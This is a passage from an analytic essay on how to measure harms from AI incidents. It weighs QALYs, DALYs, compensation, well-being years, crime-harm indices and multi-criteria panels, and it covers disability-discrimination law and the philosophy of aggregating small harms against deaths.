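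Whether a loss comes from the impairment itself or from barriers around the person matters less for incident records than for health budgets. Someone who is injured and can no longer walk, and who lives in a town without ramps, has suffered the whole loss, and the company that caused the injury can't subtract the part that ramps would have prevented. But barriers affect what would reduce the harm now, so a report should mention whether the victim has a wheelchair, an accessible home and support at work.

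### Whether the numbers rank people

Some advocates object to the scale itself, however officials use it. When a government scores a year of Deepak's life at 0.55 and a year of Valentina's at 1, it seems to say that Deepak matters less. Harris compares choosing between people by quality of life to choosing by race or gender.

Defenders answer that a health-state value describes how good a year is for the person living it. The low value of a day with a migraine is the reason to treat the migraine, and assigning that value does not insult the person in pain. Alan Williams, an economist who helped develop the QALY, replied to Harris that an improvement in health should have equal value "no matter who gets it". On this view, QALYs treat people equally because only the size of the benefit counts.

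The distinction is sound, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Harris agrees that his life may be more valuable to him when he is healthier, but he denies that others may therefore give him a weaker claim to treatment when he is less healthy. Even if the numbers don't measure anyone's worth, officials who use them to choose between lives are acting as if some people had weaker claims.

The reply fails most clearly for the 1996 disability weights, as Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord pointed out in the *British Medical Journal* in 1999. Those weights came from the person trade-off, so they involve comparing whose life to extend. Under that method, WHO's earlier weight of 0.60 for blindness implies that giving 1,000 sighted people an extra year of life is as good as giving 2,500 blind people an extra year.

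Arnesen and Nord also criticised how panel members had to reach consistent answers to two versions of the question for each condition. The first version compared extra years of life for healthy people and for people with the condition, as in the blindness example. The second asked how many people would have to be free of the condition for a year to match 1,000 healthy people gaining a year of life. If the answer is M, the weight is 1,000/M.

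Someone who values all lives equally answers 1,000 to the first question, which gives a weight of 0. The same person might think that curing 4,000 people for a year is as good as extending 1,000 lives, which gives a weight of 0.25. The procedure required panel members to make the two weights agree, so they had to give up either the equal value of lives or the value of a cure, a dilemma known as the QALY trap. The procedure then recorded this forced choice as a preference.

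The questions that replaced the person trade-off never ask whether a disabled person's life is less worth saving. This greatly weakens Arnesen and Nord's criticism, but not Harris's objection to how officials use the results.

### Recording harm instead of rationing care

These arguments developed around rationing, where people compete for treatment and someone goes without it whatever officials decide. An incident record instead describes harm that has already happened. Suppose an AI system causes the death of someone with a health-state value of 0.6 and 48 years left to live. A QALY count would record a loss of 28.8 (0.6 × 48), compared with 48 if the victim had been in full health. Years of life lost (YLL), calculated from a common life table, would be 48 in both cases.

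In the transplant case, the lower value for Deepak served to direct the liver to the patient who would gain more. Leaving 19.2 QALYs out of the disabled victim's total doesn't help another patient and only improves the record of the company that caused the death. The veil of ignorance doesn't support this discount either, because nobody behind the veil would gain from it.

A defender of QALYs can answer that the lower figure is accurate, since a death can only take away the health a person had. But an incident record has purposes besides measuring lost health accurately. Harris writes that cutting a life short wrongs the person whose life it was. The disabled victim lost all of their remaining life, just as the healthy victim did, so a common life table is better for recording deaths.

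A harm record can still turn into a rationing rule if a developer uses it to choose what to fix. Suppose a developer has time to repair only one of two faults. The first will kill ten care home residents whose health is valued at 0.6, and the second will kill seven people in full health. All seventeen have 48 years left. The faults would cause losses of 288 and 336 QALYs respectively, so a developer minimising QALY losses would repair the second, even though this saves fewer people. The YLL totals are 480 and 336, which would lead the developer to repair the first. The double jeopardy objection and the replies to it apply in full to this use of QALYs.

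An analyst using DALYs can accidentally reintroduce the discount. Suppose an alarm saves a person who is already paralysed, with a disability weight of 0.296 and 48 years left to live. The alarm prevents 48 YLL, but the person's continued paralysis adds 0.296 × 48, or 14.2 YLD, to the population's total. Comparing the totals with and without the alarm therefore credits it with averting only 33.8 DALYs. To treat victims equally, the analyst should count the 48 YLL and exclude the pre-existing disability.

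Life expectancy raises a related problem, because some disabilities shorten life. *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* notes that some theorists consider a shorter life expectancy a better reason for lower priority than a lower quality of life. Using the same life table for everyone ignores both factors. It overstates the years a person with a fatal illness had left, but it prevents a company from arguing that its victim would have died early anyway. An analyst could publish the individual estimate next to the table's figure when the difference is large.

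### Lower weights and lasting injuries

The common life table solves the problem for deaths but leaves another for injuries. If v is a disabled person's health-state value and L the years remaining, the QALYs lost are:

death of someone with the disability = v × L

disabling a healthy person = (1 − v) × L

The two harms always add up to L, the years of life left, so giving more weight to a disabled person's death means giving less to causing a disability. With 48 years left and a value of 0.6 for life with the disability, killing the disabled person counts as 28.8 and disabling the healthy person as 19.2. If disabled people's own reports raise the value to 0.9, the figures become 43.2 and 4.8.

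If deaths are measured in YLL, the first figure stays at 48, but the second still falls. The spinal injury to a 20-year-old counts as 19.5 DALYs with the GBD's weight of 0.296. If people living with such injuries gave answers that implied a weight of 0.10, it would count as 6.6, less than the death of an 80-year-old with ten years left. A company could then use evidence that disabled people live well to argue that paralysing someone isn't very serious.

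One response is to weight becoming disabled separately from being disabled. Barnes accepts that acquiring a disability can bring serious loss and disruption even if life with the disability is no worse. After a spinal injury, a person may spend months in hospital, lose a job and have to relearn everyday tasks. Suppose the first two years have a weight of 0.6 and the other 64 have a weight of 0.10. The total is then 1.2 + 6.4 = 7.6 DALYs, barely more than 6.6. The increase is small because even a bad transition is short compared with a lifetime, and no year can count for more than 1. To bring the total back to 19.5, the disruption would have to be as bad as losing about 13 years of healthy life.

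That is possible, but an analyst would need evidence for it. The analyst could ask people several years after an injury how much of their life they would have given up to avoid it. They would know what the condition is like, and the question would cover the upheaval as well as the life that followed. Adaptation could still affect their answers, and they might find it hard to imagine the life they would otherwise have had.

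Another reply is to base the complaint on the wrong of injuring someone. A person who recovers fully from an assault still has a complaint against the attacker. Likewise, a Deaf person may reasonably refuse a cure for deafness, but that doesn't permit a company to deafen people who can hear. This explains why a victim's later happiness doesn't excuse the injury, but it doesn't show how serious the injury is, because a company that bruises someone without consent also wrongs them. A count of people wrongfully injured can help a regulator decide whom to hold responsible, but a developer choosing between faults also needs to measure how serious the injuries are.

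A record could instead describe what the victim can no longer do, without judging how good the resulting life is. Ne'eman suggests something similar for medicine, with separate measures for lung function, pain or practical skills. The victim and the company can both verify a loss such as "can no longer walk or control the bladder", and the description stays the same if the victim later reports being happy. However, such measures can't be added together across different kinds of injury.

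None of these approaches gives a single satisfactory number. The most defensible record would list the people injured and the functions they lost, then give the DALY total calculated twice, once with the GBD weights and once with values from people who have the condition. In this example, the total for the spinal injury would range from 6.6 to 19.5, which reflects a real disagreement that an average would hide.

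This kind of record also departs from the usual logic of the QALY trap. Suppose one repair saves the life of a person who was already paralysed, and another means that a healthy person is paralysed in a crash that would have killed them. Both people end up paralysed with 48 years to live, but the first repair is credited with averting 48 DALYs and the second with averting 33.8. John and colleagues know of no philosopher who defends giving unequal value to equal outcomes when allocating care. The unequal values make sense in a harm record because the second crash still caused a paralysis, while the first person was paralysed before the incident.

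### Equal value of life years and other repairs

Health economists have tried to repair the QALY itself. An example from the National Council on Disability helps compare their proposals. Connie and Bill both use wheelchairs, have a health-state value of 0.5 and will die in four years without treatment. One drug would let Connie live for twenty years with the same disability, and another would let Bill live for twenty years in full health. The table adds Dana, an invented patient in full health whose drug also extends life from four years to twenty.

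| Measure of benefit | Connie | Bill | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 8 | 18 | 16 |
| Life years only | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Equal value of life years gained | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| Health years in total | 16 | 26 | 16 |
| QALYs, doubled for wheelchair users | 16 | 36 | 16 |

The equal value of life years gained (evLYG) gives every added year the same value, whatever the patient's health. The table uses a value of 1 for simplicity. Better health in the years the patient would have lived anyway counts as usual, so Bill gets 16 for the added years and 4 × 0.5 for the first four. Connie and Dana now score the same. But Bill gets no credit for spending the 16 added years in full health instead of at 0.5. All of Beth's remaining years depend on treatment, so her health in them doesn't count, and evLYG ranks 60 years of blindness above the 35 years with sight that she prefers.

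The score can also depend on how doctors divide up the treatment. If one drug extended Bill's life and another then cured his disability, the first would score 16. The second would improve twenty years that Bill could now expect to live, and would score 10. The total would be 26, while a single drug that did both would score 18. John and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier proposal by Peter Ubel and colleagues, who treated saving lives and curing disabilities as separate decisions.

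Health years in total, a measure that Anirban Basu and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids that inconsistency by adding years of life gained to improvements in quality of life, but in doing so it gives equal outcomes unequal value. Bill gains sixteen years of life and an improvement of 0.5 in each of twenty years, for a total of 26. Eight of those 26 come from improving the sixteen added years, which he would not otherwise have had. He therefore scores 24 for those years, while Dana, who also gains sixteen years in full health, scores only 16.

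Equity weights multiply the benefits of people who are worse off. John and colleagues favour a moderate form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A weight of 2 brings Connie level with Dana, but it also raises Bill to 36. The weight that equalises life extension is 1/v, which is 1.25 for a value of 0.8, so a weight of 2 would be too high for someone with a milder disability. Officials who use equity weights to express concern for the worst off can accept such differences, but those who want to treat all deaths equally would do better to count life years directly.

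Many advocates reject partial fixes to the QALY. The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund's *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) argues that publishing evLYG next to QALYs doesn't remove the discrimination. By contrast, the health-consumer group Families USA (2024) asked the government to confirm that evLYG is lawful, so that officials could use it to set fair drug prices.

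The best and simplest repair for incident records is to calculate YLL from a common life table, which gives every victim of the same age equal weight, and to apply disability weights only to harm the incident caused. If a second incident later kills the injured person, the analyst has to shorten the period of disability in the first record so that it ends at the death. Suppose the spinal patient dies in another accident ten years later, with 56 years left. The injury then counts for 2.96 DALYs and the death for 56. Keeping the original 19.5 for the injury would give a total of 75.5 DALYs, more than the 66 years the patient had left when the first accident happened.

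### The legal record in the United States

The objections first had a major legal effect in Oregon. In the early 1990s the state wanted to use a ranked list of treatments to ration care under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused permission in 1992 because it found evidence that the ranking relied in part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less. The National Council on Independent Living (NCIL), in its resolution against QALYs, cites the finding that the plan violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. HHS approved a revised plan in 1993, so Oregon could still ration care by other criteria.

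The Affordable Care Act of 2010 limits how QALYs can be used. One clause, quoted in a letter to regulators from an asthma and allergy foundation (AAFA, 2023), bars a federally supported research institute from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for what care is cost-effective or recommended. It also bars HHS from using such a threshold to decide coverage or payment in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The clause covers similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability. It restricts thresholds but does not ban calculating QALYs. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 applies a related rule to Medicare's drug-price negotiations, where officials may not treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable.

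In a 2019 report, the National Council on Disability asked Congress to ban QALYs in both Medicare and Medicaid. It acknowledged that experts disagree about whether QALYs discriminate, but found enough evidence to warrant concern, including patients' difficulty in getting some treatments in countries that rely on QALYs. The Council prepared the report with DREDF, which campaigns on the issue. The Council recommended methods that score several kinds of benefit separately, but conceded that no single alternative does everything a QALY does. ICER replied that the Council's concerns about access were legitimate but its recommendation was a mistake, because discarding quality-of-life measures would disregard what patients experience.

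HHS adopted a broader rule in May 2024 under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024), recipients of HHS funding may not use a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny people services or give them unequal access. The rule doesn't mention quality-of-life improvements. AAFA had argued for looking beyond life extension because other methods can also discount the value of a disabled person's life.

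The rule on value assessment has so far survived a lawsuit against other parts of the 2024 regulations. Texas, Florida and Alaska brought the suit, *Texas v. Kennedy*, and in August 2026 the federal government joined them in asking the court to strike the provisions on serving disabled people in their communities. The National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution* (2026) condemned the proposal but noted that it did not affect the rest of the 2024 rule. The court granted the request on 23 September. *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026), from LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, lists the main provisions the court struck, and value assessment is not among them.

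These laws concern insurance, drug prices and access to services. An AI developer that records 28.8 lost QALYs for a disabled person's death and 48 for a healthy person's probably doesn't violate any of them. But a hospital that receives HHS money could violate the 2024 rule if it used such totals to decide which patients get an AI monitoring service, because the totals give less value to keeping disabled patients alive.

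## Harms that life-years do not count

DALYs and QALYs count an incident only if it shortens someone's life or damages someone's health. Most recorded AI incidents do neither, or do so only as a side effect. The table totals each group across Atherton's roundups of new entries in the AI Incident Database from February to July 2026.

| Theme | Incidents added |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation fraud | 49 |
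| Political misinformation and influence campaigns | 41 |
| Errors in legal, official and news documents | 29 |
| Robotaxis and other physical systems | 25 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 24 |
| Sexual deepfakes and related abuse | 23 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 23 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, delusions or violence | 20 |
| Policing, civil rights and decisions by institutions | 15 |
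| Pricing, employment, gambling and profiling | 8 |

Physical systems and chatbots account for 45 of the 257 incidents, or about 18%. Some of those 45 injured nobody, including one in which a delivery robot crashed into a Chicago bus shelter. A few deaths are in other groups, including those from a US strike on an Iranian primary school that reportedly involved an AI targeting system. These counts partly reflect what Atherton was researching, but a second dataset has a similar pattern. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded up to two harms for each of 499 incidents. They recorded nine physical harms, compared with 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft, 52 of financial loss and 46 of sexualisation. Their sample excludes driverless cars and other systems that don't generate content, so it was likely to contain few injuries.

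It also contains only one case of lost benefits. Older systems that score or classify people are more likely to cause that kind of harm, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The MIT tracker covers both kinds of system. Giudici and colleagues report that 243 of its 1,498 incidents fall under discrimination and toxicity, and 112 under privacy and security. According to MIT, fraud's share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

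The 41 political incidents are weaker evidence of harm. A fake video of a candidate is a hazard to an election, and becomes a harm if it changes how people vote or whether they accept the result. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), which draws on crime reports and child-protection data, finds that observed harm from deepfakes is concentrated in intimate images, voice-clone scams and manipulation among peers, with little from successful political deepfakes of public figures.

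### Health effects and other wrongs

Some of these harms also affect health. One ChatGPT user in Atherton's list reportedly spent more than 20 hours a week with a customised "AI boyfriend" and felt intense grief whenever the chatbot's memory reset. If such dependence leads to depression, an analyst can count the depression in life-years. Privacy failures can also damage health indirectly by discouraging patients from seeking care, as *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (2026) found in some cases.

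Other wrongs don't depend on health. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database added a case in which researchers at a New York medical school reportedly put patient data into AI tools without authorisation. The school found no sign that anyone had misused the data, and probably nobody fell ill, but the patients still lost control of their records. A person arrested because of a false facial-recognition match loses their liberty, even if they recover from the shock within a day. A useful test is whether the victim would still have a complaint if their health had not changed.

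Sexual deepfakes fall into both groups. Suppose a man uses an AI tool to make a sexual video of a colleague, Maya, and posts it on a public website. She has moderate anxiety for six months and loses £1,500 in pay and the cost of getting copies removed. The GBD weight for moderate anxiety is 0.133, so her health loss is about 0.067 DALYs, or 24 days of healthy life. If she never found out, the DALY loss would be zero, no matter how many strangers watched the video.

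### Money

One way to value the harm to Maya is by the sum that would compensate her for it. Her bills come to £1,500, but courts can award far more for similar wrongs. In *FGX v Gaunt* (2023), an English judge awarded £97,041, including £60,000 for the injury itself, to a woman whose partner had secretly filmed her and posted the images on a pornographic website. US federal law lets victims of the unauthorised disclosure of real intimate images claim a fixed $150,000 without proving their losses.

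Compensation captures financial losses well and is easy to compare with the cost of a safeguard. For other harms, the amount depends on the judgement of a court or legislature. Compensation can also overlap with DALYs. The English award covered psychiatric injury, so an analyst who added the victim's DALYs to it would count that injury twice.

Economists more often use willingness to pay, the sum people would give up to avoid a harm. This measure reflects the judgement of the people at risk, but also their incomes. If two women earning £20,000 and £80,000 would each give up 5% of a year's income to avoid what happened to Maya, the same harm is valued at £1,000 for the first and £4,000 for the second. A developer who used these figures would protect rich people first.

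An analyst can reduce this bias by using one average figure for everyone, as US road-safety officials do with the value of a statistical life, or by giving more weight to a poorer person's money. UK Treasury guidance suggests a weight equal to the ratio of incomes raised to the power of 1.3. If the richer woman earns four times as much, the poorer woman's £1,000 would count as £1,000 × 4^1.3, or about £6,060 at the richer woman's income. That is more than the richer woman's £4,000, so the weighting can reverse the original ranking.

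Income weights don't fix how the question is framed. Asking Maya what she would pay to prevent the video treats her safety as something she has to buy from a man who has no right to threaten it. If researchers asked how much she would accept to allow it, she might name a far larger sum or refuse any offer. People typically demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. A 2014 meta-analysis by Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt found that the ratio of the amount demanded to the amount people would pay averaged about three across all types of goods, including health and the environment, and was clearly smaller for ordinary private goods.

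The choice of survey respondents also matters. Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who weren't using the system. If a developer surveyed its customers about a safeguard against sexual deepfakes, it would reach people who might make them and many who never would, but it might miss the people depicted.

A company that counts only its own costs would miss even more. *Whose Risks Count?* compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to US investors, as they must when a risk is financially important. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms such as disinformation and the concentration of power. They omitted it for 42% of incidents involving fraud and manipulation, where the loss often falls on the victim of a scam advertisement and not on the platform that ran it. The study measures disclosure, not cost,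 so some companies may have failed to report expensive risks. But one would expect this pattern if harm to outsiders rarely costs companies much.

### Well-being years

A well-being year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, as reported in surveys on a scale from 0 to 10. If Maya's score falls from 7 to 5 for one year, rises to 6.5 for the next, and then returns to 7, she loses 2 + 0.5, or 2.5 WELLBYs. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, so her loss is valued at £32,500.

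This method captures shame, lost trust and withdrawal from friends, even when none of them amounts to an illness. It also counts a point equally for rich and poor people. The judgement is largely Maya's own, because the figures come from how she rates her life rather than how others imagine a deepfake would affect it. But the analyst assumes that a fall from 7 to 5 is as bad for her as for anyone else.

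Comparing Maya's loss with a death also requires assuming a level of life satisfaction at which life is no better than being dead. If that level is 0, someone who dies with 48 years left at a satisfaction of 7 loses 336 WELLBYs, as much as in 134 cases like Maya's. If it is 2, the person loses 240, as much as in 96 such cases.

Life satisfaction can fall for many reasons, so researchers would need Maya's answers from before the incident or a comparison with similar people, and incident databases include neither. The method also misses wrongs that people don't notice. If Maya never found out about the video, her measured loss would again be zero. A party that won an election through deepfakes might even raise total life satisfaction, if its supporters gained more satisfaction than its opponents lost.

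### Prison sentences as weights

Criminal law already ranks many wrongs that cause no physical injury. Lawrence Sherman, Peter Neyroud and Eleanor Neyroud set out the Cambridge Crime Harm Index in 2016. It weights each offence by the number of days in prison that English sentencing guidelines give as the starting point for an offender with no previous convictions. A murder counts as 5,475 days and a rape as 1,825. The index uses guidelines rather than actual sentences because repeat offenders get longer sentences, although their victims suffer no more than other victims.

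Suppose the guidelines gave a starting point of twelve weeks for posting a sexual deepfake. The offence against Maya would count as 84 days, so one murder would equal about 65 such offences. In DALYs, a death at 40 equals about 720 cases of anxiety like hers. The index gives the deepfake more weight than DALYs do because it counts the wrong as well as the illness, and the offence would still count as 84 days if she never found out.

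The council that writes the sentencing guidelines makes the judgement, within limits set by Parliament. Sherman and his co-authors see this as a source of democratic legitimacy. But the law changes more suddenly than harm does. Sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult became a specific offence in England and Wales only in January 2024, so the same video could have had a weight of zero a month earlier. Sentences also reflect the offender's intentions and the need to deter others. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 sets a maximum of two years for publishing such images of an adult, so an analyst who used that maximum would give Maya's case 730 days instead of 84.

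An index based on days served also depends on the offender's age. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, includes a case from Almendralejo, Spain, where AI-generated nude images circulated at a school in 2023. A court sentenced 15 schoolchildren, who were as young as many of their victims, to a year's probation. The index would give these offences no weight because the young offenders served no days in custody.

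The biggest gap in a crime-harm index is harm that involves no crime. An agency that wrongly stops someone's benefits because of a faulty algorithm may have committed no offence, and discrimination in hiring is usually a civil matter. The index is useful for comparing scams with sexual deepfakes, but it can't cover AI harms as a whole.

### A panel that weights the dimensions

In multi-criteria scoring, a panel rates each harm on several criteria and decides how much each criterion counts. The best-known example is a 2010 comparison of 20 drugs by David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips, which used 16 criteria, such as deaths, crime and damage to families. At a one-day workshop, experts gave the most harmful drug on each criterion a score of 100 and scored the others relative to it, with 0 meaning no harm.

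The experts then set the weights by swing weighting, judging how much the full step from 0 to 100 on each criterion mattered compared with the same step on the others. Adding up the weighted scores gave totals of 72 for alcohol, 55 for heroin and 54 for crack cocaine.

The next table uses invented scores to apply the method to Maya's case and a £5,000 scam. Panel A gives distress 50% of the weight, control over one's own image 30% and money 20%. Panel B gives them 20%, 10% and 70%.

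| Harm | Distress | Control over image | Money | Total, panel A | Total, panel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake | 100 | 100 | 30 | 86 | 51 |
| £5,000 scam | 40 | 10 | 100 | 43 | 79 |

The panels agree on every score and still rank the two harms in opposite orders. The weights also depend on what else is on the list. Atherton lists the case of a father in Somerset who reportedly lost £140,000 to a deepfake advertisement. If the panels added his case, it would score 100 for money and the £5,000 scam would drop to about 4. Panel A would then have to raise the weight for money, because the step from 0 to 100 would cover a much larger loss. If it kept the weight at 20%, the smaller scam's total would fall from 43 to about 24, although nothing had changed for its victim. Swing weighting is meant to prevent this mistake, which is easy to make when people consider only how "important"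 money is in general.

Multi-criteria scoring can include any wrong the panel recognises, including a video that Maya never sees. Its main weakness is that the scores depend on who sits on the panel. After the government dismissed Nutt as its drugs adviser, he founded the committee that supplied most of the experts. He and his co-authors reported that only large changes in the weights would alter the ranking much, but that doesn't show that other people would choose similar weights. Critics also objected that alcohol scored highly partly because so many people drink it, which mixes severity with exposure. A panel scoring AI harms would first need to decide whether it was scoring one deepfake or all deepfakes. Steve Rolles and Fiona Measham argued in 2011 that the scores also mixed the effects of drugs with the effects of drug laws.

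*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close to this method. It surveyed 272 experts in several rounds, using a severity scale much like the MIT tracker's. The scale's lowest level covers financial losses under $10,000, "noticeable bias" and a contained breach of basic data. Experts who follow these examples accept the scale designers' rough exchange rates between harms. With swing weighting, the panel would have to choose the rates itself and could publish them. The panel should include people who have experienced the harms, since experts may know little about how a sexual deepfake affects someone's life.

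### Leaving the dimensions separate

An analyst can also publish a profile that lists unlike harms separately instead of adding them up. Maya's profile would list six months of anxiety, £1,500 in costs, a sexual video she never agreed to, and the number of copies still online. The MIT tracker does something similar by grading each incident separately for every category of harm. With a profile, readers can see what happened to the victim and apply their own weights.

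A profile still depends on which dimensions the analyst records. *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* recorded discrimination only when a news article mentioned it, so using an AI tool to create nude images didn't automatically count as discrimination. The paper says its count of discrimination is probably too low.

The larger drawback of profiles is that they can settle a choice only when one option prevents more harm on every dimension. Suppose a developer can build either a filter that prevents 100 sexual deepfakes like Maya's or one that prevents 300 scams of £5,000. Neither filter is better on every dimension, so the developer needs some rule for trading one dimension against another. The MIT dashboard uses a simple rule that classes each incident by its highest grade in any category. But this rule treats an incident with one severe harm the same as an incident with five, and it assumes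 that "severe" means the same in every category.

The developer could instead apply several sets of weights to the profiles and see whether the choice changes. Under panel A's weights, the deepfake filter prevents 8,600 points of harm and the scam filter 12,900. Under panel B's, the figures are 5,100 and 23,700. The scam filter prevents more harm in both cases, so the developer doesn't have to decide which panel is right. If the scam filter prevented only 150 scams, the deepfake filter would prevent more harm under panel A's weights but not under panel B's. The developer would then have to say how much financial loss it considers as bad as Maya's loss of control over her own image.

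## Many moderate harms against a few grave ones

A developer that adds up weighted harms will eventually have to compare a death with a very large number of slight harms. Suppose the developer knows exactly what will happen, so probability plays no part. One fault in its software will kill a 40-year-old, another will give many people a mild headache for an hour, and there is time to repair only one. The developer then only has to decide whether and how to add the headaches together.

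### The additive view

On the additive view, an outcome is as bad as the sum of the harms in it, whoever suffers them. If a headache has any fixed weight above zero, enough headaches are worse than a death. The GBD weight for a tension headache is 0.037, so an hour-long headache counts as about 0.000004 DALYs. Roughly 11.4 million of these headaches equal the 48 DALYs lost in a death at 40.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends a harsher form of this consequence, arguing that it is permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent a large enough finite number of headaches. Many people reject this because they think killing is wrong even when it leads to a better outcome. That objection doesn't apply to the developer, who is only choosing which group to protect. A harm metric needs a ranking of outcomes, and someone can accept Norcross's ranking without accepting that the killing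 is permissible.

### The transmitter room and limited aggregation

The best-known case against adding up harms without limit comes from T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Jones, a worker in a television station's transmitter room, is trapped under equipment that has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him now by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, or wait an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks they should free him now, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's.

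Comparing complaints only one at a time would mean saving one person from death instead of a million from paralysis, which few people accept. Limited aggregation is the view that many smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one, but only if they are serious enough to be relevant to it. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a principle of this kind, "Aggregate Relevant Claims". It is meant to explain why many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden before saving one from death, but would save one from death before sparing any number of people a very minor harm.

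The view needs a test of relevance. Daniels, in *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, describes the philosopher Frances Kamm's test, which asks what a person would have to give up to help someone else. Nobody is required to sacrifice an arm to save a stranger's life, so enough saved arms may outweigh a life. Anyone ought to put up with a headache to save a life, so headaches are not relevant to a death. Hart's *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* describes a similar test in Voorhoeve's 2014 account, which makes a lost finger irrelevant to a death because it would be wrong to prefer saving one's own finger to saving another person's life.

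### A chain from death to headaches

Norcross's main argument against a cut-off starts from comparisons that most people accept. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but mild headaches for a billion people are worse than one sprain. A broken ankle is worse than a sprain, but enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle. If the same holds at every step up to severe mutilation and then death, some number of headaches must be worse than a death.

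Someone who wants to avoid this conclusion can deny one of the steps, most likely the top one, by saying that a death is worse than any number of lesser harms. Norcross replies that one death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Denying a lower step looks even less plausible, because it would mean that, say, one broken ankle is worse than any number of bad sprains.

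One can also accept every step and reject the conclusion by denying that "better than" is transitive. If it is transitive, then whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion mild headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then every option is worse than one of the others.

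Larry Temkin, who doubts that "better than" is transitive, suggested that badness scores can have ceilings. In his example, two years of torture might score 7, while a sore hangnail never scores above 1 however long it lasts. Norcross tests this with a series of lives in which the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long at each step. Temkin agrees that each life is worse than the one before, so the scores have to rise from 7 at every step. But the last life contains only hangnail pain, so the ceiling requires its score to be no higher than 1, which contradicts the rising scores.

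Defenders of limited aggregation can answer that their principle is for deciding whom to help in a particular choice and doesn't rank outcomes. A headache can be relevant to a sprain, and a sprain to a broken ankle, without a headache being relevant to a death. This answer is reasonable for a rescuer choosing between two groups, but it doesn't help someone designing a metric, because a metric gives every outcome a number, and the ordering of numbers is always transitive. A designer who wants to ignore slight harms has to set a cutoff somewhere, and a harm just below it will count for nothing while a barely worse one counts in full.

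### What happens when choices are combined

Limited aggregation also has trouble when people combine separate decisions. Joe Horton raised this problem in 2018 as a "fatal dilemma", which Hart's paper sets out and tries to answer. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose a lost finger is relevant to paralysis but not to death, and a safety team makes two decisions:

- On Monday it can prevent one death or 10,000 lost fingers. The fingers are irrelevant, so it prevents the death.
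- On Tuesday it can prevent one death or twenty cases of paralysis. Paralysis is relevant to death, so it prevents the twenty cases.

Now suppose the team has to make both decisions together. It can prevent either the harms it chose to prevent before, one death and twenty cases of paralysis, or the harms it chose not to prevent, one death and 10,000 lost fingers. If the two deaths cancel out, only the paralysis and the lost fingers remain to be compared, and enough lost fingers outweigh the paralysis. The team should then prevent the second set of harms, reversing the choices it rightly made on Monday and Tuesday.

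It could avoid this by ignoring fingers whenever there is a death on the other side, but that leads to a different oddity. Suppose 10,000 fingers outweigh twenty cases of paralysis. Add the death of someone with 48 years left to the fingers' side, and the death of someone with 47 years left to the other. The fingers' side gained the greater harm, but it now counts as less serious, because the death on the other side makes all 10,000 fingers irrelevant.

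Hart argues that the dilemma is neither real nor fatal. Hart also points out that accounts of relevance give weight to each person's own perspective and to how competing claims affect it, so it isn't so strange that a lost finger stops mattering once somebody may die. But a developer who used the rule would set different priorities depending on whether its engineers reviewed faults weekly or quarterly, which is a serious defect in a metric. A plain sum doesn't have this problem, because combining two decisions can't reverse both of them.

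### Small risks of death for small benefits

A second argument for adding up harms starts from how people treat risk. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, says it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. But most people would run such a risk to avoid a day-long headache, for example by driving to a pharmacy. So it also seems better for five million people to run the risk than to have the headache. If both judgements are right, five million such headaches are worse than one death.

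A defender of limited aggregation can reply that each driver risks their own life for their own relief, and that the risk is worth taking for every one of them when they take it. Letting Jones suffer is different, because he bears all the harm and the viewers get all the benefit.

Norcross's example of speed limits challenges this reply. A national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year and make travel somewhat less convenient, yet most people don't think the government is obliged to impose it. Some of those who die are pedestrians, who gain little from faster cars. It doesn't help to say that nobody knows in advance who will die. Norcross imagines a governor who wants to kill the few survivors of a disaster in New York. Bombing the city without knowing who they are is no better than rounding them up and recording their names first.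 Anyone who thinks the limit should be 50 has to explain why it shouldn't be 30, or why private cars should be legal at all.

Faster roads also get people to hospitals and jobs, which aren't trivial benefits, so the example is not decisive. People may also accept road deaths out of habit. But the example is still good evidence that hardly anyone gives preventing deaths absolute priority over convenience. The reply about consent still matters for AI, because someone who uses a chatbot to save time can choose its risks in a way that a pedestrian in front of a driverless car cannot.

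### Oregon's first ranking of treatments

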